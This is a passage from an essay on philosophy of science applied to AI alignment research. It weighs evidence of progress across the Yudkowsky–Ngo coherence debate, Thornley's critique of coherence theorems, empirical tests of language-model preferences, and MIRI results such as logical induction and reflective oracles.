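The philosopher Menon has objected that even if Dawid is right that these arguments raise a theory's probability, they may not raise it enough to matter. Cabrera argues in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that they are weak reasons to believe a theory but good reasons to work on it, which is Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit. Dawid resists this for physics, because he thinks the best reason to work on a theory is that it is probably right, and because physicists want knowledge for its own sake. But he grants that medical researchers looking for a cure may assess an untested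 approach only to decide whether to work on it. Alignment researchers are in much the same position, so even on Dawid's account his arguments may mainly justify pursuit.

Dawid's three arguments would give the conceptual alignment programs fairly weak support. Few people have looked for alternatives, and not for long, and there is no record of similar theories passing their tests. When critics questioned the prior probabilities his argument needs, Dawid replied that they were plausible "in a successful research field", according to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023). A pre-paradigmatic field can hardly claim to be successful. Unexpected explanation is the most useful of the three arguments here, because a single program can supply it. If a concept defined to solve a puzzle about self-reference also solves one about bargaining, that is a good sign, unless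 the two puzzles are really the same.

Dawid's arguments also apply only to theories that should yield predictions once researchers understand them well enough. String theory may be approaching that point. *String theory finally testable with power of AI* (King's College London, August 2026) announced that physicists had used AI tools and a candidate for dark matter to test the theory's extra dimensions.

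### What would show that deconfusion has happened?

Agent foundations researchers often describe their aim as deconfusion, which means replacing a muddled question with one precise enough to answer. According to the note *Deconfusion*, they have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but they are still too confused to define them. They expect robust practical solutions to require this work first, but the note offers no test for whether the work has succeeded.

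Asking researchers whether they feel less confused would be a poor test, because people also feel clearer once they get used to a set of words or stop talking to anyone who disagrees. Counting open questions is no better. The pupils in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* begin with a formula and a proof, and by the end one of them has "nothing but problems". Yet they are less confused. They had assumed that everyone knew what a polyhedron was, and now they can name the solids they disagree about and the step of the proof that fails for each one.

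A better sign of progress is that people can now do something they could not do before. The Church–Turing thesis passes this test easily, because a precise definition of "mechanical procedure" let mathematicians prove that no such procedure would solve certain problems, including some unrelated to the original debate. A more modest test would be to collect cases that used to divide researchers and see whether people who had no part in writing the new definition sort them the same way when they use it. Continued disagreement would be fairly strong evidence that the confusion remains, but agreement would not prove that the definition is right, since people can apply a bad definition consistently.

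A commenter on the online post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests that researchers should usually choose ideas by asking whether they are getting closer to understanding what is happening. The commenter adds that outsiders will look at whether problems are getting solved, so researchers should occasionally check whether their ideas are likely to help solve them. This approach is sensible, but a funder can make little use of a researcher's private sense of understanding.

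### Frameworks that lead to better frameworks

The post proposes judging a framework partly by whether it will lead to better ones. Its author recalls asking Wentworth whether natural abstraction was a good paradigm for alignment. Wentworth said no, but thought it would probably lead to one closer to the right paradigm, which he guessed was perhaps three paradigms away. The author also recalls, though unsure of the details, that Wentworth and Greenblatt disagreed about AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may not be aligned. Greenblatt thought control offered a practical plan for the near future, while Wentworth doubted it would lead to anything better.

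The criterion works well in hindsight. Cauchy's proof turned a question about solids into one about rubber sheets, and later mathematicians built much of topology on that kind of thinking. Lakatos remarks that Euler "did not even dream of this". But Cauchy's contemporaries could hardly have predicted what would follow from the proof, and the post's author doubts that anyone can judge this accurately in advance.

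The criterion could also excuse every failure. If the real results always belong to a framework two or three steps away, no present failure counts against the program, and we again face Feyerabend's question of why we shouldn't wait a little longer. Applying the criterion to past work is safer. After several years, a program's researchers should be able to name a later framework that solved something the earlier one could not, and explain how it drew on the earlier one. They need to show this connection because the solution may have come from outside the program, as it did for Prout's idea about atomic weights.

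Another commenter suggests asking whether a line of research has to be right about many things to be valuable, or whether most of its value comes from finding out where it is wrong. Cauchy's proof was valuable in the second way, because mathematicians learned more from the counterexamples to its steps than from the original formula.

### Signs of progress and their imitations

Each sign of progress has an imitation that can look much the same from outside.

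| Sign of progress | Possible imitation | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A sharper concept | New vocabulary for an old idea | People can decide cases or derive results that they could not before |
| A theorem that bears on the original question | A theorem about an easier question | The researchers can name the simplifications and go on to remove them |
| A definition repaired after a counterexample | A definition changed only to exclude it | The new condition comes from the step that failed and covers other cases |
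| No alternative found | Little searching, or requirements that exclude rivals | Supporters of rival ideas accept the requirements and also find nothing |
| Unexpected explanatory reach | An idea loose enough to fit anything | Some possible results would not fit |
| A good track record | A list of successes | The list includes the failures |
| Deconfusion | Familiarity with a group's jargon | Outsiders can use the new question without the group's help |
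| A framework that leads to better ones | A succession of frameworks | The later one solves something by using the earlier one |

New vocabulary is probably the easiest imitation of progress to produce by accident. Cabrera uses the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This is almost certainly true, but it only renames what we wanted to explain. Someone who attributes a model's persistence to its "agentic structure" may be doing the same. One check is to put the ordinary words back and see whether any conclusion is lost.

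When researchers prove a theorem about an easier question, the switch is harder to notice because the theorem is true. In Lakatos's classroom dialogue, a pupil notices that the first version of the proof's third step works only for the tetrahedron, where everyone already knew the formula held. Simplifying is acceptable if researchers later put back what they left out, as Newton did with his early models and Carnap, in Lakatos's view, did not.

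The amount of mathematics a research program generates is also weak evidence of progress. Dawid doubts that inspiring new mathematics makes a physical theory more credible. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found spaces of many dimensions fruitful partly because they went beyond what seemed physically realistic. Idealized agents may be fruitful for the same reason. It is easier to prove theorems about a reasoner with unlimited time and memory than about any machine someone could build, so a long list of such theorems may reflect how far researchers have simplified the problem.

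## Should a deep theory be asked for advance predictions?

The idealized agent that alignment researchers discuss most is the expected utility maximizer. It gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent enough to describe this way, so it does not, for instance, prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

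In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, debated in an online chat whether this idea describes the AI systems people will eventually build. Yudkowsky expected any system good enough at solving new problems to pursue outcomes in roughly this way, which was much of why he expected alignment to fail. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted.

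### Crisp abstractions and evocative metaphors

Ngo argued that people easily overrate a theory that fits the data they already have, and that falsifiable predictions are nearly the only reliable protection against this. He thought that if expected utility theory supports strong claims about machines that nobody can test yet, it should also reveal something about things we can test.

Ngo explained in the comments afterward that most theories meant to unify many subjects are too vague even to be wrong. His example was that economics isn't a branch of fluid dynamics just because money flows and economies can be turbulent. Expected utility is well defined in a few artificial settings, but he couldn't tell whether applying it to minds in general was any better than talking about turbulent economies. An impressive advance prediction would be evidence that Yudkowsky had a precise abstraction and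 not just an "evocative metaphor".

Yudkowsky answered that a deep theory seldom makes surprising predictions, because people have usually noticed the same facts already for shallower reasons. For example, evolutionary theory implies that people will enjoy sex, which doesn't sound like a prediction because everyone already knew it. But if evolution hadn't shaped our minds, we might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills. Similarly, he saw evidence for expected utility in the fact that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine these preferences and probabilities when they act. He added that we know of only two general problem-solvers, natural selection and humans, and he thought that people who refuse to draw conclusions from those two will rely on some other theory without admitting it.

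He also thought Ngo was treating expected utility like Newton's theory of gravity when it is more like arithmetic or probability. Nobody judges probability by whether it has led to the discovery of a planet, as Newton's theory did. On this view, Ngo should have asked how we know that a real system is close to the abstraction, rather than whether the abstraction has an impressive record of predictions.

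This distinction is a good one, but it supports Ngo's position. No observation could refute the mathematics of expected utility. But the claim that trained machines will come to resemble expected utility maximizers is about the world and could be false even if the mathematics is correct, so it is fair to ask for predictions from that claim.

Yudkowsky did make an advance prediction during his chat with Ngo. He said that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on possible futures. It will then roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo replied that he had asked for successful predictions, and in 2021 it was too early to check this one.

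### Wentworth's bacteria

Wentworth offered a prediction that biologists could check sooner. A bacterium needs several resources, such as amino acids, membrane lipids and ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell. It can often turn resource A into resource B and B into A, which is useful because its surroundings may contain too much of either. If converting A to B and back uses energy, the bacterium should not run both reactions at once.

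Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. At any given time, we should be able to assign a value v to each substance such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products. Suppose a cell spends one ATP to turn A into B, then turns B back into A at no cost. If we count the spent ATP as worthless and both reactions are running, the values must satisfy:

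v(A) + v(ATP) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A)

Together these give v(ATP) ≤ 0, so energy would be worth nothing to the cell. A biologist who recorded which reactions were running could therefore find that no sensible set of values fits them.

The expected-utility version of the prediction also involves probabilities. The value of a store such as fat should be a sum of its values in the environments the organism might meet later, weighted consistently. Wentworth called this version less developed than the one without probabilities. He had seen no experimental results on either and told readers to treat both as advance predictions.

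He admitted the prediction is trivial to anyone who understands the theory deeply, since it only means that organisms don't waste resources. A biologist who had never heard of utility would probably expect the simple version too, because natural selection selects against waste. The general version, with one set of values for a whole network of reactions, is more demanding. Wentworth also expected exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. If biologists found a cycle that seemed wasteful, he would guess it did something useful nobody had understood yet.

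### When is it fair to blame a hidden cause?

Adam Shimi, who was studying how alignment researchers reach their conclusions, complained that Yudkowsky and Wentworth offered no way to show their theory was wrong. To him, Wentworth's guess about wasteful cycles sounded like a plan to keep the theory even if the prediction failed. Wentworth replied that the guess was also a prediction. If researchers examined the anomaly and found nothing new, he would count that as very strong evidence against the theory.

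Another commenter compared the theory with thermodynamics. If an inventor presents an engine that seems to beat the Carnot limit, the maximum efficiency of an engine that runs on heat, physicists assume that it has a hidden source of energy. Enough such engines, or a better theory that explained them, could change their minds. Shimi worried less that a deep theory might be false than that it might not apply to the case at hand. A fuel cell, for example, can beat the Carnot limit without breaking any law of physics, because it does not run on heat.

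A third commenter thought that critics should have to show exactly where the theory fails to fit AI. Ngo objected that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the same rule would require us to accept deep theories linking AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic until someone refuted each one.

Physicists can reasonably suspect a hidden energy source in an apparent perpetual motion machine because many measurements have supported thermodynamics, and because they can calculate how much energy is unaccounted for, open the machine and look. Le Verrier's proposals about Neptune and Vulcan were similarly useful because astronomers knew where to point their telescopes to check them.

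If a theory's defenders can suppose a hidden cause whenever they need one, they can protect the theory from any counterexample, even if it is empty. Ngo asked about a person who turns down money out of honor, and Yudkowsky suggested that honor might help to bring about some outcome. Perhaps it does, but if we can explain every refusal by supposing another hidden value, no choice could count against the theory. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has made this objection more generally. If an "outcome" can be a whole history of the universe, any behavior maximizes some utility function, because we can always give the highest utility to the history that actually happened.

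Wentworth's prediction mostly avoids this problem, because its outcomes are measurable stocks of chemicals. Its weak point is the search for a hidden function, because biologists can nearly always imagine a use for a wasteful reaction, and Wentworth set no limit on how long they may look. The test would have been better if he had specified in advance what share of reactions could break the rule.

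### What the coherence theorems prove

Yudkowsky also had a mathematical argument for expecting coherence. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and get back to the original drink with less money. A capable agent should avoid such losses, so it should end up coherent. Writers on AI safety had long cited "coherence theorems" to support this.

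In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley found that none of the so-called coherence theorems establishes the claim usually made for them. He took that claim to be that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

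| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions | It does not mention dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other starting conditions | They do not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
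| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for suitable probabilities | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose you cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and your wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and nobody can represent you as maximizing expected utility.

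An agent might prefer A to A⁻, a slightly worse version of A, but have a gap between B and each of them. It might then swap A for B and B for A⁻, and so end up worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. He argues that this policy prevents all exploitation of this kind and never makes the agent act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can anticipate its own later choices.

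Defenders objected that his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. Yudkowsky's looser definition covers any theorem showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating choice must have some kind of coherence, and several of the theorems qualify. The defenders may be right about the term, but the argument about AI still needs completeness, and none of the theorems in the table establishes it. Wentworth and David Lorell later published what they called a toy coherence theorem, which LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* lists among posts on the dispute.

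Coherence arguments may still support a weaker claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that they give us reason to expect pressure toward goal-directedness. Such pressure wouldn't guarantee goal-directedness, but if it exists, AI systems should probably become more coherent as they become more capable, and researchers can look for that trend.

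### Coherence in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order, in case a model favored whichever came first.

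They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability increases from one-half toward one as μₓ rises above μᵧ. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit, a single ranking explains most of what the model picks.

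The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular like the tea, coffee and juice example, compared with a quarter if choices were random. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes, as expected utility requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

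This is a partial success for the theory. Many people had assumed that language models have no meaningful values, and Yudkowsky had made his prediction more than three years earlier. But Lakatos's standard for a novel prediction also requires that rival theories not expect the result, and they might have expected this one. If we ask models which of two cities is larger, the better-informed ones will give fewer circular answers, but that doesn't show that they want cities to be large. Similarly, a model that has learned how people rate events could rank the 500 outcomes consistently without wanting any of them.

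The experiment also can't settle Thornley's question, because requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" leaves no way to record a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Thornley's test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether a model that had wavered between the two now chooses the improved one consistently.

Some of the values they reported were alarming. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose the midpoint for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. This suggests that the forced choice produced the ranking, though it doesn't refute the broader finding, because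 valuing all lives equally is coherent. Khan and colleagues also gave opinion surveys to five models. Trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

### Do models act on their rankings?

A consistent ranking matters for safety mainly if a model acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the ranking experiment with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. For each entry, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The entries came in pairs, one for an outcome the model ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked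 low.

A panel of other language models judged the entries without seeing the promises. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better and the judges could tell, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of the time against entries written without one. The promised outcome did matter when it was plainly harmful, and those entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no promise attached.

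This comes close to testing the second half of Yudkowsky's prediction, that a system will use its weights to divide limited resources, and the result goes against him. Other evidence is more favorable. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose, and again found that more capable models had stronger and less circular preferences. Those models also tended to avoid longer versions of tedious tasks, although training often rewards them for doing tedious work.

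But the preferences that researchers find also depend on how they measure them:

- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. A model that puts the customer's limit at $300 for one room and $250 for another should also judge that the customer would be indifferent if the first cost $50 more. The answers to the two kinds of question disagreed so much that no single utility function fitted both. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so this is only indirect evidence about their own preferences.
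- *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to direct questions to predict the final round of several games. The most consistent error concerned the model's own payoff.
- In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty described models' later actions much better than stated preferences did. Wang and colleagues describe the coherence found there as only moderate.

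A defender of the theory can reply that these models are not capable enough yet. That is another hidden cause, and whether it is a fair one depends on what the defender will predict from it. If limited capability explains why models don't work harder for the outcomes they prefer, stronger models should work harder for them when someone repeats Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. A defender who commits to that now is making the kind of prediction Ngo asked for. If much stronger models still win about half the time and the defender gives the same excuse, Shimi's complaint will be justified.

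## What has agent foundations solved?

Expected utility is only one part of the theory of agents that MIRI set out to build. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein listed open problems that they thought researchers could make progress on right away and that few others were studying. We can check what has happened to each problem since.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain the kind of answer they wanted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a player's next move does not follow necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play ideally by searching the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what a practical chess program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same for intelligent agents in general, so by their standard an algorithm that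 nobody can run may still solve a problem on their list.

| Problem | What the agenda asked | Rough verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | What probabilities should a reasoner with limited time give to mathematical statements? | Largely solved in principle, but with no usable algorithm |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a program did something that it will not in fact do? | Open in general, with good results for special cases |
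| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | Partly solved, for trust in one's own later beliefs |
| World models: naturalized induction | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Reformulated, and solved for an idealized predictor |
| World models: ontology identification | How can an agent find the things it is supposed to care about in its own model of the world? | Open |

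The agenda also covered corrigibility (accepting correction from people) and how machines could learn human values. But the program's best-known theorems concern the problems in the table.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory can't handle uncertainty about mathematics. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give φ a probability of 10 percent.

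In July 2016 MIRI announced that it would soon publish a breakthrough on this problem, and the paper followed in September. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 percent. Every day the reasoner posts prices, and a slow process of deduction adds some newly proved theorems to a public list. Traders use the prices to decide what to buy and sell. Each trader is a program that must choose its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

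A trader exploits the market by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. To define this exactly, let a world W be any way of labeling sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. If a trader makes the trades T₁, T₂ and so on, its net worth in W on day n is:

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

The trader exploits the market if this number has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all worlds still possible on each day. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

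Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until someone proves the sentence, the trader could in principle lose everything spent so far. After that, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day. A reasoner who wants to prevent these gains has to raise the price.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose mathematicians have proved that at least one of φ and ψ is true, but cannot prove either one. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. At least one set of shares must pay out $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead in every possible world.

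Markets like this run into a paradox when they trade sentences about their own prices, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell if the price is 50 cents or more, because it is then false. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would settle the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader who goes from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

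Their main theorem is that a computer program can produce such a market. On day n, the program merges the first n polynomial-time traders into a single one, with a spending limit for each trader and less weight for those later in the list. It then tries out possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the merged trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Over all days these gains add up to at most:

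1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

The merged trader can therefore never gain more than a dollar. If any single polynomial-time trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so no such trader can.

Much of what people want from a good reasoner follows from this one criterion:

- Prices settle down in the long run, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
- The final prices obey the laws of probability, with $1 for every theorem and nothing for every contradiction.
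- Prices can get ahead of proof. Suppose a slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. From some day on, a logical inductor gives a high probability to "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, perhaps long before anyone could run the program that far.
- If the late digits of π are really hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- The market's estimates of its own current prices are accurate, and it generally gives more weight to its later prices than to its present ones.

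Logical induction is the program's strongest result. In Laudan's terms, Garrabrant and colleagues removed a conceptual problem, the conflict between the laws of probability and the fact that reasoners have limited time. Logicians and philosophers had been proposing requirements for such reasoning since at least 1950, and some earlier proposals had failed badly. For example, no computer can even approximate one attractive way of assigning probabilities to sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues knew the requirements and were presumably looking for something that met them, so their success is less surprising than an unexpected result on a separate problem would be. Still, it is impressive that the logical induction criterion implies good calibration and sensible probabilities for the digits of π, since it mentions neither.

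"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm a "partial solution" and says it is not intended for practical use. The algorithm has to simulate an ever-growing number of traders and search through sets of prices by trial and error. The paper also proves that no program can calculate how long to wait for any logical inductor's prices to become accurate, so a faster version would have the same limit. Such a program would give us dates by which the price of a provable sentence should have passed 90 cents, 99 cents and so on. The price of an unprovable sentence always stays some distance below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these dates. We could then determine whether any given sentence has a proof, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that.

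A user also cannot direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, because the algorithm has no mechanism for allocating its computation among questions. Garrabrant and colleagues listed this as one of four open problems. They hoped their method would eventually inspire practical tools, as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction had. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. It is also impossible to run, but statisticians now routinely combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones.

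Ten years later, other researchers seem to have used logical induction mainly in theoretical work. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. But logical induction doesn't suit everyone who works on the subject. A logical inductor gives weight to methods that have predicted well so far, whereas *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) aims to estimate a quantity from explicit arguments about it. The difference could matter for safety, because a system's good track record doesn't explain why it will keep behaving well.

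### Decisions, trust and self-prediction

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the agenda's question about decision theory. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself, so both make the same move. Defection looks better if we imagine changing one's move while the other's stays fixed, but that is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein asked for a general account of what would follow if a program chose differently. Such an account would also have to cover a copy written in another programming language, or an opponent that makes the same choice only 98 percent of the time.

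Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the best-known result in this area, by Bárász, Christiano and colleagues. Two programs play the game once and can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, using Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, but they do cooperate. The argument depends on Löb's theorem:

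If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ

Here PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves φ, and □φ is a sentence in PA meaning "φ has a proof". Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can prove that if φ has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, so both programs cooperate. If PA proves only true things about the programs, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

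Soares and Fallenstein had already cited this theorem in 2014, so it can't count as progress since then. Andrew Critch later made it more realistic by showing that cooperation still happens when FairBot searches only proofs up to a certain length, as long as that length is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this kind of cooperation in Lean, a program that checks proofs. We would have to know how long the search must be before building such an agent, and Levine lists this as an open problem. A rival method does not use Löb's theorem. Its programs usually simulate each other but occasionally cooperate without simulating, so that the process ends.

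None of this gives a general account of what would happen if a program acted differently. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues left open the closely related question of how to reason sensibly about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993, a mathematician could usefully discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the proof in 1994, anything can be derived from that assumption, but the earlier answers still seem more reasonable. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes a different approach to decisions. It defines rationality for agents that face decision problems repeatedly and don't know all the logical facts, including agents whose opponents can predict them. This seems closer to what a real system needs, but it doesn't answer the agenda's question about counterfactuals.

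Löb's theorem also explains why Vingean reflection is hard. An agent might want to reason that its successor thinks as it does and that its own reasoning is sound, so the successor's conclusions are true. But to say that its own reasoning is sound, it would have to accept "if φ has a proof, then φ" for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every sentence, including false ones. Logical inductors partly avoid this problem because they can put a high probability on their own future beliefs without proving that those beliefs will be right. But trusting a later version of the same market is easier than trusting a different and smarter agent, so the original problem remains.

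The program has a better record on world models that include the agent. Solomonoff's predictor considers all computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so it can't consider a world that contains a predictor like itself. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that adding computing power to cover more hypotheses does not help, because an ideal predictor for the larger set again falls outside that set.

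In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way around this with a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether another program with access to the same oracle will output 1 with probability greater than p. Normally the oracle answers correctly, but if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers at random, the program outputs 1 half the time and there is no contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues used a similar idea a year later when they required traders to respond continuously to prices.

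A reflective oracle lets an ideal predictor be one of its own hypotheses. Kusum uses this to show that such a predictor can also learn from incomplete models. For example, every even bit in a string might copy the one before it while the odd bits follow no computable rule. The basic version of Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, although a corrected version succeeds. Kusum's result also covers models that only set upper and lower bounds on a probability.

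Reflective oracles have attracted researchers beyond the original team, which is some evidence that the idea is useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a similar oracle exists in a theory of agents that learn alongside one another. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends reflective oracles as a perhaps underappreciated way to place an ideal agent inside its world, because an algorithm can approximate such an oracle more closely the longer it runs.

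But a predictor that can think about itself was only part of the agenda, which also included working out which possible worlds could contain a given algorithm and how to score an agent made of the same material as its surroundings. An agent with a reflective oracle still has no body that something could damage or alter. Ontology identification is further from a solution. If we tell a machine to make diamonds and define a diamond by its carbon atoms, the machine has to find carbon atoms in its learned model of physics, which might not contain atoms as we think of them.

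### Three newer frameworks

After 2016, researchers in the program mostly looked for better ways to state problems. Three of the resulting frameworks let people say or prove something new.

The standard model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary, with observations coming in and actions going out. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2021) treats that boundary as one of many ways to divide the world into agent and environment. Each division is a frame, which we can picture as a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each thing the environment could do, and the resulting world in each cell. Two colleagues working on a project can be a single agent in one frame, while in another frame one of them is the agent and the other is part of the environment. The mathematics relates these frames to one another, so we can define exactly when one agent is part of a larger one.

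Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with learners whose hypotheses may all be false. Most guarantees in standard Bayesian theory assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, which is implausible for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result over that set. Theorists can then state guarantees for a learner that understands only some features of its environment.

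The clearest new theorem comes from work on factored space models. Researchers usually draw causes and effects as graphs, with arrows between variables, and use the arrows to work out which variables are independent. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that this fails when one variable is an exact function of others. Let X be the energies of all the particles in a gas, Y their average, and Z a noisy measurement of Y. Once we know Y, the individual energies give no further information about Z. Y also gives no further information about Z once we know all the energies, because we can calculate Y from them. No causal graph can represent both of these facts and Z's dependence on the gas.

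Their solution is to describe the possible outcomes as combinations of independent factors, such as the results of separate dice. A variable's history is, roughly, the set of factors it depends on, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. The results of two dice are structurally independent, but the first result and the total are not, because both depend on the first die. They prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also holds for conditional independence, although conditioning can add factors to a history. If we learn that two coins landed the same way, each result then depends on both coins.

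Garrabrant and colleagues extended a central theorem about causal graphs to variables at different levels of detail, so that a gas's temperature and its particles can appear in one model. Two of the six researchers were at universities, one in Amsterdam and the other in Frankfurt and Copenhagen. They have not yet shown that the theory helps with real AI systems. It covers only discrete variables, and they are interested in using it to study neural networks but have not developed that application.

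### The research that MIRI kept private

During these years most of MIRI's effort went into a separate set of projects, which it began in 2017 and mostly kept unpublished. The institute warned that its public papers did not represent its research as a whole. Soares described the part that excited him most as an attempt to find practical new foundations for AI without relying on gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks.

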